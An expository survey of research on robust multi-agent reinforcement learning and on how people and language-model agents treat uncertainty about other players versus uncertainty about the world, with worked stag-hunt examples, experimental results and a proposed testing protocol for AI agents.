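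Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty*, write the value of state s to player i as

V<sub>i</sub>(s) = average over joint actions a of [ r<sub>i</sub>(s, a) + min<sub>P</sub> Σ<sub>s′</sub> P(s′) V<sub>i</sub>(s′) ].

Here r<sub>i</sub> is the player's immediate reward, and the minimum is over the transition probabilities P that the player considers possible after joint action a in state s. The average uses the players' actual policies, so under this formula Ann knows how Bob chooses his actions but doesn't know the exact transition probabilities.

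Shi and colleagues limit how much probability the worst case may move from one outcome to another. If Ann's simulator puts the stag there with probability 0.8 and the limit is 0.1, she plans for 0.7. If both play R, the result is then worth 19 to her instead of 21, so she must be 79% sure that Bob will play R, up from 71%, before she plays it herself. With a limit above 0.3, she never plays R. Caution about the stag affects her choice the way some extra doubt about Bob would, although her belief about Bob hasn't changed.

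Small errors in the model can matter much more in games than in this example, because the players react to one another. Shi and colleagues describe a game between a fisherman and the authorities in which the fisherman loses his licence after 100 punishments. Changing one parameter of the environment from 0.049 to 0.051 switches the equilibrium the players learn from one in which he loses his licence to one in which he is never punished. The robust equilibrium is the same in both environments.

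Robustness can also change the type of game, because each player may guard against a different error in the model. A game that is zero-sum under the nominal model is generally not zero-sum in the robust version.

### Whether to average over Bob first

Learning a robust policy takes a lot of data. The number of samples required for Shi and colleagues' guarantee grows with the number of joint actions, which is almost 9.8 million for ten agents with five actions each. Two later papers avoid this growth, but they treat the other players differently.

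In *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Gai and colleagues (2024) average over the other players' actions and then take the worst case around the result. They argue that this is closer to how people handle uncertainty about others. The number of samples needed grows with the sum of the players' action counts, which is 50 in the example.

A calculation in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) shows why the order matters. Suppose Bob has two equally likely moves, one leading to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0, and the worst-case analysis may move half of the probability.

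- If Ann takes the worst case for each move, the good move falls to 1/2 and the bad one stays at 0, so the average is 1/4.
- If she averages first, she has an even chance of each state. The worst case can then move the whole chance of the good state to the bad one, leaving her with 0.

The second calculation takes the worst case over Bob's randomness and the world's errors together, so it is more pessimistic, and Ann can no longer tell which of the two she is guarding against.

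Wang keeps the first order and still avoids the growth. The number of samples depends on the largest action count of any single player, but it rises faster with the length of the game and the accuracy required. For ten-step games with five actions per player, a limit of 0.1 and a tolerated error of 1, Wang's bound becomes the lower one at about nine players, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

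Other successors change the setting. *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* (2025) covers games in which players aim for a high long-run average reward, and *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) covers learning through play in state spaces that may be continuous.

### A shared worst case for teams

If every member of a team prepares for its own worst case, they may prepare for different conditions. Suppose two agents control the heating and cooling of one building. If one prepares for a cold spell and the other for a heatwave, their actions may suit neither kind of weather. Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization*, prove that the agents' separate choices match the best robust team action if they all use the model that is worst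 for the team.

The experiments used simulated building control, training agents in one climate and season and testing them in others. VDN, QMIX and QTRAN are standard ways of dividing a team's value among its members. The figures are normalised returns after both the climate and the season changed.

| Training | VDN | QMIX | QTRAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.440 | 0.478 | 0.654 |
| Earlier robust method, trained on several environments | 0.624 | 0.383 | 0.520 |
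| Shared worst case | 0.627 | 0.520 | 0.733 |

The gain over ordinary training is clear for VDN, but the earlier robust method did just as well with VDN. The gain for QMIX is smaller than the standard error of either figure. When only the season changed, all three gains were under 0.05. Qu and colleagues also found that robust training didn't necessarily lower returns in the training environment, and sometimes raised them.

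The next test added noise to the agents' observations in the StarCraft battle with the three retreating units. A little robustness raised the win rate, but too much lowered it. In all these tests the teammates had trained together, so the results don't show how the agents would perform with a new partner.

### Training against the worst opponent

Other work makes agents robust to other players' policies. In 2019, Shihui Li and colleagues introduced M3DDPG, which applies the previous section's worst-case reasoning by training each agent as if the others were acting to hurt it.

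*Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Byeon and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with others in a StarCraft-like game. The study combined 63 opponent strategies with different starting distances to make 189 configurations. Teams trained on 3, 10 or 30 configurations and were then tested on both these and new ones. The opponents reacted to the team's actions but didn't learn. The table shows win rates averaged over five battles and all three training sizes.

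| Method | Familiar configurations | New configurations |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, a standard team method | 61.0% | 34.5% |
| MAPPO that also infers the configuration from past play | 64.4% | 40.1% |
| M3PPO, a worst-case method similar to MAPPO | 40.1% | 15.3% |
| M3DDPG | 12.6% | 2.7% |
| LEICA, Kim and colleagues' method | 78.2% | 59.5% |

Worst-case training did worse than ordinary training even against new opponents. This is partly because the test measured average results against varied strategies, while worst-case training prepares an agent for an opponent's most harmful behaviour. Worst-case training might have done better against an opponent that searches for weaknesses.

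LEICA treats the opponents as part of the environment but learns how the team can influence them. It divides the state into features that the team's actions change immediately, such as its own positions, and features that respond later, such as the enemy's movements. It then rewards agents for changing the first kind in ways that affect the second kind or the team's success. When the researchers removed this reward, the win rate against new configurations in the middle-sized test fell from 56.5% to 28.1%, so identifying the opponent's strategy was more useful when agents also learned to steer its reactions.

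### Choosing the environment and the opponent together

The methods above guard against either the world or the other players. MAESTRO, which Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains an agent for both in two-player zero-sum games. It chooses pairs of an environment θ and an opponent π′ by the student's *regret*:

regret(θ, π′) = best possible return in θ against π′ − the student's return in θ against π′.

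The student tries to minimize its largest regret, which differs from planning for the worst return. A track that no driver can finish gives a terrible return but no regret, so MAESTRO doesn't favor it, and the student would learn nothing from it. Regret depends on the best possible return, which is usually unknown, so it has to be estimated. One common estimate uses how far the student's results exceed its predictions, because a gap suggests that it still has something to learn.

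Invented regrets for a racing agent show why the choice should be joint:

| | Cautious opponent | Blocking opponent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winding track | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Narrow track | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Average | 2.5 | 7 | |

A program that picks the track and the opponent separately, each by its average regret, chooses the winding track and the blocking opponent, a combination on which the student's regret is 5. The student's main weakness is being blocked on a narrow track, where its regret is 9. Blocking is a much bigger problem there because the student has no room to pass.

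*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes how MAESTRO finds pairs of opponents and environments where the student has high regret. MAESTRO keeps a population of opponents and a list of high-regret environments for each one. When it samples a new environment, it estimates the student's regret against a particular opponent and adds the environment to that opponent's list. The student then trains again on the high-regret pairs.

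Samvelyan estimated regret for 16 random environments against every opponent in the population, in a laser-tag game and a car-racing game. As in the invented table, the pair with the highest regret could differ from the pair found by using the two averages separately. MAESTRO's agents beat agents trained with methods that chose opponents and environments by separate rules, in matches across ten training runs for laser tag and five for racing. During training, the laser-tag levels gained more walls and the racing tracks gained more sharp turns.

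This is good evidence that difficulty depends on the combination, at least when the agents are rivals. The match results are weaker evidence that joint selection itself helps, because they compare complete training methods that differ in more than one way.

### Varied partners or varied environments

In cooperative games, varying an agent's partners or its environments during training can help it work with strangers. This goes further than the ad hoc teamwork described earlier, in which the designer supplies a list of partner types.

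DJ Strouse and colleagues varied the partners in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). They trained agents separately in the cooking game Overcooked, each playing with a copy of itself, and saved versions from different stages of training so that the collection included beginners as well as experts. They then trained a new agent to cooperate with all the saved versions. With unfamiliar programs and with people, it scored higher than agents trained with copies of themselves, with a population of agents learning at the same time, or with imitations of people. The people also preferred it as a partner.

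Kunal Jha and colleagues took the opposite approach in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025). Their agent trained with only one partner, but across a huge range of tasks. The researchers wrote two programs that can generate billions of solvable coordination problems, including new Overcooked kitchens. The agent learned to cooperate with many new partners on new problems, and it did better than competing methods when working with people.

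| | Strouse and colleagues | Jha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Partners in training | Many, with different levels of skill | One |
| Environments in training | A few fixed kitchens | A very large range of generated tasks |
| What was new in the test | The partners | The partners and the tasks |
| Main result | Better cooperation with new programs and people | Better cooperation with people, without varied partners in training |

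Training an agent in new kitchens can also prepare it for new partners. Two copies of an agent trained in a single kitchen can memorise a routine in which one always brings onions to the same counter. A stranger who uses another counter puts the agent in a situation it has never seen. If the kitchen changes every time, no fixed routine works, so the agent has to respond to where things are and what its partner is doing. Jha and colleagues suggest that agents trained this way develop general norms of cooperation.

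The two kinds of uncertainty are therefore harder to separate in training than in an agent's beliefs. Ann can hold one probability for the stag and another for Bob, but the states she learns from depend on both. An agent that seems to misunderstand a new partner may partly be failing to cope with an unfamiliar state, and training in varied environments can correct that.

In some games, though, varied environments can't replace varied partners. Suppose Ann trains with a copy of herself on thousands of stag hunts with different values of w, and they learn to play R whenever w is high. She has never met anyone who plays L when the stag is almost certain to be there. She would need such a partner in training, or a way to learn from Bob's moves when she meets him.

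Adding variety to training isn't always enough either. In Kim and colleagues' tests, MAPPO teams that trained on 30 configurations won 53.5% of battles in those configurations but only 17.2% in new ones.

### Changing only the co-players

In 2021, Joel Leibo and colleagues released Melting Pot, which they designed to test how agents cope with new co-players in a familiar environment. They call the physical environment and its rules a *substrate*. Developers may train their agents on the substrate as much as they like, but not with the co-players used in the test. The first version had more than 80 test scenarios, covering subjects such as social dilemmas, resource sharing and the division of tasks.

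In each scenario, some players come from the group under test, called the *focal population*. The others come from a *background population* that the designers trained in advance. Only the focal players' average return counts towards the score. In some scenarios the focal players are the majority and have to cope with a few newcomers. In others they are visitors and may have to adapt to an established group's habits.

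One substrate is a version of the stag hunt in which players walk around collecting resources that determine how they will play. Agents that trained only with one another may all have learned to hunt stag and so get high returns. A scenario can then place one of them among players who hunt hare. Leibo and colleagues found that such tests reveal weaknesses that don't show up in training results.

Since the substrate stays the same, a lower score than in training must come from the change of co-players. But the agent didn't necessarily predict them badly. In a game about a shared fishery, greedy newcomers may use up the fish, and an agent that predicts their behavior perfectly may still do badly because it never trained with so few fish. To tell the two explanations apart, a tester could start the agent in an equally empty fishery with its training partners.

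## Testing whether an agent treats the two kinds differently

A tester can also find out whether an agent treats doubt about a partner differently from doubt about the world. The principle is to keep the payoffs fixed and change only what decides the outcome. In the stag hunt, Ann's R always pays 25 or 5 euros and her L pays 20 or 15, but Bob's move can come from three sources:

- **Known odds:** a machine picks R with a probability that Ann knows.
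- **Unknown odds:** a machine picks R with a probability that she doesn't know.
- **Another player:** a real Bob chooses for his own reasons.

If Ann thinks R is equally likely in all three cases, her expected payoffs are the same, so any difference in her choices reflects her attitude to the source of the uncertainty. The unknown-odds case is necessary because a real Bob's odds are also unknown. Without it, a general dislike of unknown odds would look like a dislike of depending on Bob.

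### An experiment with people

Bruttel and colleagues made this comparison with the stag hunt and entry game used here. In 2021, 228 people, nearly all of them students, took part in Berlin in groups of 12. They stated *certainty equivalents*, the sure payments that they valued as much as an uncertain prospect. Everyone went through the conditions in the same order:

1. **Known odds.** Subjects valued the wide and the narrow gamble at eleven probabilities each, from 0 to 100%.
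2. **Unknown odds.** They valued both gambles again and guessed the odds, which the researchers had derived from Berlin weather data.
3. **Another player.** In each game, they chose L or R and estimated how many of ten other participants would choose R. They then valued both the action they had chosen and the one they had rejected.

The computer drew a random amount of up to 30 euros. Subjects received that amount if it was at least their stated value, and otherwise played the gamble. This encouraged honest valuations, because misstating a value in either direction could leave subjects with the option they liked less.

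Only one randomly drawn decision counted for payment, so the valuations gave nobody a new reason to choose L or R in the game. This avoids the problem with side bets that Aumann and Dreze illustrated.

### Separating pessimism from dislike of the source

Ann might value a game at less than its average payoff because she is pessimistic about Bob, or because she dislikes depending on him whatever he does. Bruttel and colleagues give each attitude its own parameter. If π is her stated probability of getting the better result from her chosen action, its value to her is

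(π + α) × u(better result) + (1 − π − α) × u(worse result) − δ.

Here u is her utility for money, which the researchers estimated from her valuations at known odds. The parameter α measures optimism, and a negative α means pessimism. The parameter δ measures dislike of the source, and a negative δ means she likes it.

A test can distinguish dislike from pessimism because dislike lowers the value of both of Ann's actions, while pessimism lowers the value of the action she chose and raises the value of the one she rejected. Pessimism has opposite effects because the move by Bob that is bad for one action is good for the other.

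For example, suppose Ann values money at face value and thinks that Bob will play R in the stag hunt with probability 0.7. On average R is worth 19 euros and L 16.5, but she values them at only 17 and 16. The equations are then

R: 19 + 20α − δ = 17

L: 16.5 − 5α − δ = 16

The solution is α = −0.06 and δ = 0.8. She values the game as if Bob's probability of R were 0.64, and would also give up 80 cents to avoid depending on him. Her valuation of R alone would not have been enough to separate these two effects.

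The results below are for the 125 people whose answers passed the researchers' consistency checks and allowed both parameters to be calculated.

| Source of uncertainty | Median α | Optimists and pessimists | Median δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown odds | 0 | 53 and 58 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | −0.065 | 41 and 73 | 0 |
| Entry game | 0.214 | 92 and 26 | −0.073 |

The typical subject was pessimistic in the stag hunt and optimistic in the entry game. Subjects did not generally dislike strategic uncertainty, since none of the median values of δ differed significantly from zero. But not everyone was indifferent, as δ in the stag hunt was positive for 51 subjects and negative for 62.

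In both games, subjects gave extra weight to the possibility that the other player would choose differently from them, an outcome that is bad for them in the stag hunt and good in the entry game. Bruttel and colleagues suggest that subjects do this as a precaution against the other player reasoning differently. The extra weight could also come from careless answers about beliefs, because α is the gap between the probability people state and the one their valuations imply.

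In the entry game the optimism looks misplaced. Of the 126 people who passed the checks, 101 chose R. Against opponents who behave like that, L is worth about 21 euros and R only 16.

### How much the exclusions matter

Bruttel and colleagues excluded 102 of the 228 subjects, or 45%. Some had valued the action they rejected above the one they chose, 45 times in the stag hunt and 63 times in the entry game. Another 19 violations came from people who valued a lottery that never pays its higher prize above one that always does. Some people broke more than one rule. The researchers suspected that the excluded subjects had misunderstood the payment method. They had planned both the exclusion rules and a check on the full sample in advance.

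However, the first rule, which excludes everyone with a reversed ranking, tends to remove the lowest values of α. The more pessimistic people are about their chosen action, the closer its value comes to that of the rejected action, or the further it falls below it. In the full sample, the median α is lower in both games, at −0.133 in the stag hunt and 0.104 in the entry game. Both medians are still significantly different from zero, so the direction of the finding looks sound, but its size depends on which participants are included.

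Averages give a weaker result than medians because a few estimates are extreme. Average α did not differ significantly from zero at the 5% level in the entry game, and in the stag hunt it differed significantly only when the excluded subjects were counted. The difference between the entry game and the other two conditions was more robust.

### Why earlier experiments found more dislike

In *Trust, risk and betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) gave each decision maker a choice between a sure $10 and a risky option that paid either $15 or $8. They asked how likely the $15 would have to be for the person to take the risk. Someone who cares only about the average payoff should take it at any probability above 2/7, or about 29%.

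| What decides the outcome | Who else is affected | Average minimum probability |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Nobody | 37% |
| Chance | A passive recipient | 32% |
| Another player | That player | 54% |

The other person's payoffs were the same in the last two cases: $10 if the decision maker played safe, $15 after a good outcome and $22 after a bad one. Concern for that person's income therefore can't explain the 22-percentage-point gap. Bohnet and Zeckhauser attribute it to *betrayal aversion*, the extra distress people feel when someone lets them down. They acknowledge that a dislike of losing control, or of having to judge someone's trustworthiness, could produce the same gap.

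A single threshold per person can't separate these explanations. For someone who values money at face value, a gap of 22 points could mean any of the following:

- She discounts the stated probability by 22 points, which is pessimism.
- She would pay about $1.54 to avoid depending on another person, whatever happens.
- Being betrayed feels like losing a further $3.50 or so.

The groups were also small, with 25 to 31 decision makers each. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011) note that a 2007 study only partly replicated the result. But in *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008) found that thresholds were generally higher when the outcome depended on a person than when it depended on chance, across six countries including Brazil, China and Oman.

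Bruttel and colleagues, describing an earlier version of Greiner's *Strategic uncertainty aversion in bargaining* (2023), report that it found a substantial aversion to strategic uncertainty, possibly stronger than the aversion to unknown odds. Subjects paid high prices to keep their payoffs from depending on their partners, although they thought their partners would probably decide in their favour. In Asen Ivanov's 2011 experiment, by contrast, more subjects liked strategic uncertainty (32%) than disliked it (22%).

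Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty in Coordination Games*, an early version of an article from 2009, compared a coordination game with a lottery. Subjects could take a sure payment or try for 15 euros. In the lottery, they won with probability 2/3. In the game, they won if a given share of the other group members also tried. In groups of four in Frankfurt, people gave up the following sure amounts on average:

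| What winning requires | Highest sure payment refused |
|---|---|
| A third of the others | €9.30 |
| The lottery's 2/3 chance | €7.60 |
| Two thirds of the others | €6.60 |
| All the others | €4.90 |

People who avoided the lottery also tended to avoid the coordination games. But the sure payment was part of the game, so raising it made everyone less likely to try to coordinate. Bruttel and colleagues point out that the thresholds therefore can't isolate a person's attitude to strategic uncertainty. A low threshold may just mean that the person expects others to take the sure payment.

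Differences in design probably explain much of the disagreement. In Bohnet and Zeckhauser's game, the other player gains $7 by letting the decision maker down. In the stag hunt, if Bob expects R, he loses 10 euros by playing L, so he has little temptation to betray Ann. The earlier studies also measured the overall reluctance to depend on others, whereas Bruttel and colleagues divided it into pessimism and dislike. None of these experiments used Bruttel and colleagues' two valuations in a trust game, so it is unclear whether betrayal aversion would appear there as a positive δ.

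### What trust games reveal about language models

In the usual trust game, a sender with $10 passes some of it to a receiver. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the receiver can return any part of the tripled amount. Sending money is profitable if the receiver returns more than a third of it.

Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, measured what 20 language models expect receivers to return. They showed a model five past exchanges and asked what share the receiver would return next. They used the answer to simulate five new exchanges, showed these to the model and repeated the process 30 times. Five exchanges provide only a little evidence, so the answers drift towards what the model expected before it saw any.

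In experiments with people, receivers return an average of 37.2%, so senders get back about $1.12 for each dollar they send. GPT-4.1's expectations were closest to this human pattern, while GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast expected less. A model that expects less than a third back has a good reason to send nothing, even if it doesn't dislike depending on others.

Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025), in *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, studied choices instead of expectations. Older models played ten rounds as the sender against a program that always returned 0%, 50% or 100% of what it received. The table shows their earnings as a share of the most they could have earned.

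| Instruction | Share returned | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 0% | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| | 50% | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| | 100% | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Seek risk | 0% | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| | 50% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| | 100% | 1.00 | 0.98 |

When the goal was profit, o3-mini sent little or nothing, even to a receiver that returned everything. A similar model, o1-mini, reasoned as if there were only one round and a selfish receiver would keep the money. The receiver followed a fixed rule and had no incentives, so o1-mini was wrong to reason about them. DeepSeek-R1 considered sending small amounts first to see what came back. When instructed to seek risk, o3-mini sent everything, even to a receiver that returned nothing.

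A trust game alone can't show why a model sends money. If it sends $5, which is tripled before it reaches the receiver, the model may expect a good return, be willing to take risks, or want the receiver to have $15. A *dictator game*, in which the receiver can't return anything, helps measure generosity. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, found that GPT-4 sent $6.90 in the trust game and $6.30 in the dictator game. People sent $6.00 and $3.60. GPT-4 may therefore have sent most of the money in the trust game out of generosity rather than trust.

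*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) made a similar comparison with the *ultimatum game*, where the other player can reject an offer and leave both with nothing. A player who fears rejection should offer more than in the dictator game, but only five of ten models offered more.

### Matched comparisons on language models

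No published study appears to have run all three of Bruttel and colleagues' conditions on language models, but two have made part of the comparison.

Xie and colleagues offered models a sure $5 or a 46% chance of $10. GPT-4 took the risk 72% of the time when the 46% was the chance that another player would honour its trust, but only 21% of the time when it was the chance of winning a bet. People took it 54% and 29% of the time, respectively.

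This difference seems to be the opposite of betrayal aversion, but generosity could explain all of it because the two prompts did not match. In the version with another player, taking the risk also raised that player's payoff from nothing to $10 or $20, while the bet involved nobody else. On average, taking the risk cost the model 40 cents and gave the other player $15.40.

*Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) came closer to testing this. They trained copies of the model Qwen3-32B on invented documents that described AI users as mostly helpful or mostly exploitative. Each copy saw a record of ten past exchanges, then played the sender in a trust game. Either a person or a random device decided how much to return, and in both cases another participant kept the rest.

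| Training documents and past record | Sent when a person decides | Sent when a device decides |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful users, poor returns | $4.30 | $5.40 |
| Exploitative users, poor returns | $0.08 | $7.19 |
| Helpful users, good returns | about $8.60 | $8.90 |
| Exploitative users, good returns | $7.30 | $9.00 |

The record was the same in both columns, so the second row shows a very large effect of the source, but it doesn't show that the model responded well to the device. With such poor returns, sending $7.19 makes sense only if the model predicted better returns from the device or was deliberately giving the other participant money.

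A second model, OLMo-3.1-32B, also sent more to a device than to a person after the exploitative training, but the gap was smaller ($3.50 against $1.50). The study had no condition with stated odds, so it can't separate the effect of unknown odds from the effect of dealing with a person.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that when models chose between a 50/50 gamble and an urn with unknown odds, most almost always chose the known odds, a far stronger preference than people typically show. A model with this preference could avoid options that depend on other players simply because the odds of what those players will do are unknown.

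### A protocol for an AI agent

A developer could adapt the human experiment as follows:

1. **Write three matched versions of each game.** State the odds in one version, leave them out in another and let a real second agent choose in the third. In the last two, show the same record of past moves. Keep the other party's payoffs in all three versions, with a passive recipient where a machine decides, so that generosity has the same effect throughout.
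2. **Use both a stag hunt and an entry game.** People's optimism had opposite signs in the two, so either game alone could give a misleading picture of an agent's general attitude.
3. **Ask for the belief in a separate conversation.** The agent might otherwise adjust its forecast to justify its choice, or the reverse. Ask, for instance, how many of 100 similar agents would pick R.
4. **Offer sure amounts in place of each action.** A series of simple choices between a sure amount and the gamble is easier to understand than the random-offer method. The second agent must not know about these offers, because they could change what it expects.
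5. **Reword and relabel.** Swap the letters and their order, change the story and leave out the name "stag hunt", which a language model has probably read about.
6. **Repeat every prompt.** A single sampled answer says little about how often an agent picks an action.
7. **Score the belief and the response separately.** *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) uses a similar separation of beliefs from risk decisions in tasks such as drone navigation and clinical triage.

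The developer should also decide whether to give the agent a goal. Telling the agent to maximise its average payoff tests its competence, while leaving the goal open tests its own attitudes. The difference between o3-mini's results under its two instructions shows how much this choice can matter.

Rewording a prompt reduces an error that repeating the same prompt does not. Suppose, with invented figures, that the share of R choices varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 15 points. If each condition uses only one wording, a 20-point gap between conditions could easily come from the wording, even after thousands of samples. With 20 wordings per condition, the standard error of each average falls to about 3.4 points, so wording alone would be unlikely to produce a 20-point gap.

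To score the results, the developer needs the true frequency of R among the second agents. The cost of a wrong belief is the amount the agent would lose at the true frequency if it chose the best response to its stated belief. The cost of a poor response is the amount the agent loses, by its own estimate, when it doesn't choose that best response. In the following invented results for the stag hunt, the second agents play R 80% of the time, so always playing R earns 21 euros on average and always playing L earns 16.

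| Agent | Stated probability of R | How often it plays R | Average payoff | Cost of wrong belief | Cost of poor response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 40% | 18 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0.5 | 0% | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 40% | 18 | 5 | 1 |

Agents A and C behave identically but need different corrections. A predicts its partners perfectly but fails to act on its predictions. C underestimates its partners, and its poor responses partly make up for that, so the two costs don't add up to its actual loss of 3 euros. If the developer corrected only C's responses, C would always play L and its payoff would fall from 18 to 16.

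The three versions of the game can then show why A responds poorly. Suppose that it gives R a probability of 0.8 in each version, and that R really has that probability:

| What decides the outcome | How often A plays R | Cost of poor response |
|---|---|---|
| Known odds | 95% | 0.25 |
| Unknown odds | 60% | 2.00 |
| Another player | 40% | 3.00 |

A plays R 55 percentage points less often with another player than with known odds. Unknown odds alone account for 35 of those points, and the other 20 are specific to having another player. A developer who had skipped the version with unknown odds and no other player would have attributed all 55 points to distrust of other agents.

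## What language-model agents believe about others, and whether they act on it

In the invented stag hunt results, agent A had an accurate belief about its partners but didn't act on it, while agent B acted on a wrong belief. Researchers have tested real language models for both faults. They checked whether a model can reason about an opponent when the prompt describes how the opponent thinks, whether it can infer this thinking from the opponent's past moves, and whether it then chooses the best response.

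### Games that reveal depth of reasoning

Level-1 and level-3 players both play R in the entry game, so an observer can't tell them apart. Zhang and Sarkar call a game *level-K distinguishable* if all the levels from 0 to K choose different actions. A game with finitely many actions can be level-K distinguishable only up to some K, because the sequence of best responses must eventually repeat an action.

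A model may also have read the answers to well-known games during training, so Zhang and Sarkar changed the numbers in three known games and built a new one, Ring 11–20. Five players sit in a ring, and each names a whole number from 1 to 20. A player receives that many points, plus 10 if the number is exactly 3 below the left neighbour's and another 3 if it is exactly 7 above the right neighbour's.

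A level-0 player ignores the bonuses and names 20. A player at any higher level expects both neighbours to be one level lower.

| Number expected from both neighbours | Points for naming 3 less | Points for naming 7 more | Points for naming 20 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 + 10 = 27 | not allowed | 20 | 17 |
| 17 | 14 + 10 = 24 | not allowed | 20 | 14 |
| 14 | 11 + 10 = 21 | not allowed | 20 | 11 |
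| 11 | 8 + 10 = 18 | 18 + 3 = 21 | 20 | 18 |

The sequence runs 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13 and then returns to 20, so the game distinguishes levels 0 to 9. The jump from 11 to 18 exposes shortcuts, because a model that noticed the first three steps and kept subtracting 3 would name 8 at level 4.

The other three games lack this safeguard, because their steps are constant or nearly so:

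- **Modified 11–20:** two players each name a number from 50 to 70 and receive that many points. Naming exactly 2 less than the opponent earns 24 more, and naming exactly 1 less earns 8 more. Successive levels name 70, 68, 66 and so on.
- **All-pay auction:** two players bid from 0 to 10 for a prize worth 12, and both pay their bids. A tie splits the prize. Successive levels bid 0, 1, 2 and so on.
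- **Demand game:** two players each demand from 1 to 20 out of a prize of 20. If the demands don't fit, the lower one earns 80% of its amount and the higher one earns nothing. Successive levels demand 20, 19, 18 and so on.

### Told the opponent's level, or left to infer it

Zhang and Sarkar tested four models against opponents at levels 0 to 9, so correct play required levels 1 to 10. In one condition, the prompt described how the opponent reasons. In the other, the model's only information about the opponent was 30 of its past moves, which the model could look up. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, first with the description and then with the past moves.

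| Model | Modified 11–20 | All-pay auction | Demand game | Ring 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 / 81.0 | 54.0 / 14.0 | 49.0 / 2.0 | 41.1 / 61.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0 / 90.5 | 92.5 / 10.0 | 83.5 / 1.0 | 86.0 / 64.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5 / 90.0 | 87.5 / 14.0 | 88.0 / 2.5 | 71.1 / 65.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 89.5 / 80.5 | 91.0 / 18.0 | 86.5 / 0.5 | 86.7 / 55.0 |

When given a description, three of the models usually reached the right level, well beyond the three or four steps that people manage. Sonnet did much worse, but at least 91% of its choices in every game were within one level of the target. Beyond level 4, it tended to make the opponent's own move instead of the best response to it. The individual steps in its written reasoning were nearly always correct, so its chain of reasoning was one step too short.

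Greater depth may not be the cause, because the prompt changed at the same point. It described opponents up to level 3 in words and named the higher levels by number.

When models saw only an opponent's past moves, their accuracy stayed high in the modified 11–20 game, fell to 10–18% in the auction and fell almost to zero in the demand game. Zhang and Sarkar conclude that having to infer the opponent's level from its play reduces accuracy sharply, and more in some games than in others. But some of the drop probably comes from their scoring. They generated the past moves with a version of the logit formula, so opponents sometimes departed from their level's move, more often in some games than in others. A model still got credit only for the best response to the level's exact move.

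Their formula gives the following figures for a level-2 opponent, assuming that its next move is as noisy as its past ones.

| Game | Level-2 move | How often the opponent makes it | Reply scored as correct | Reply that earns most on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | 66 | 95% | 64 | 64 |
| Ring 11–20 | 14 | 67% | 11 | 20 |
| All-pay auction | 2 | 63% | 3 | 4 |
| Demand game | 18 | 43% | 17 | 14 |

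In the demand game, the reply scored as correct earns 5.8 on average, while a demand of 14 earns 10. A model that made the best use of the past moves would therefore get no credit.

Many of the errors fit this explanation. In the auction, where the best reply is one step from the scored one, 78–90% of choices were within one level of the target. In the demand game, where the gap is larger, at most 6% were that close. Against a level-9 opponent in the modified 11–20 game, the scored answer was 50, but the models chose 70 in 64 of 80 trials. Zhang and Sarkar describe this as falling back on the level-0 choice, but with the noise, choosing 70 earns 70 points and choosing 50 earns about 68.

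In the ring game, however, the models gave the scored answer more than half the time, although naming 20 would often have earned more, so they weren't simply calculating the best reply to the record.

Accuracy was also higher in trials where a model's written reasoning mentioned that the opponent was thinking about the model's choice. DeepSeek v4 Pro, for instance, was right in 21% of those trials and 10% of the others. Such reasoning may not have improved its play, since a clearer record could have made both the reasoning and the right answer more likely.

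### A fixed level in smaller models

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, studied how Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters play when they aren't told how their opponents reason. In the guessing game, where the target is two thirds of the average guess, larger models mostly chose lower numbers, which suggests deeper reasoning.

Two models were exceptions. The 32-billion-parameter model chose 44.4 at every randomness setting. That is the highest number left after two rounds of ruling out choices, and it doesn't match any level of reasoning that starts from 50. The 3-billion-parameter model chose about 0.9 when Teo stored its parameters with 4-bit precision and 44.5 with 8-bit precision, so a model's apparent level of reasoning can depend on how its parameters are rounded.

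Teo also had groups of four copies of a model play a public goods game for ten rounds. Each player received 20 tokens per round, and every token contributed returned 0.4 to each of the four. Contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round in the human data, but rose on average by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round at every model size. Teo concludes that a model retrieves a level of reasoning that suits the type of game and keeps it, without revising its beliefs between rounds.

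The rising contributions are weaker evidence for this than they may seem, because four similar copies that contribute similar amounts see little reason to change. Human groups usually contain some people who contribute less, and those who try to match the average then lower their own contributions. The 32-billion model did respond when Teo told it the others' average contribution. It raised its own contribution by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token in that average, about as much as people who cooperate conditionally.

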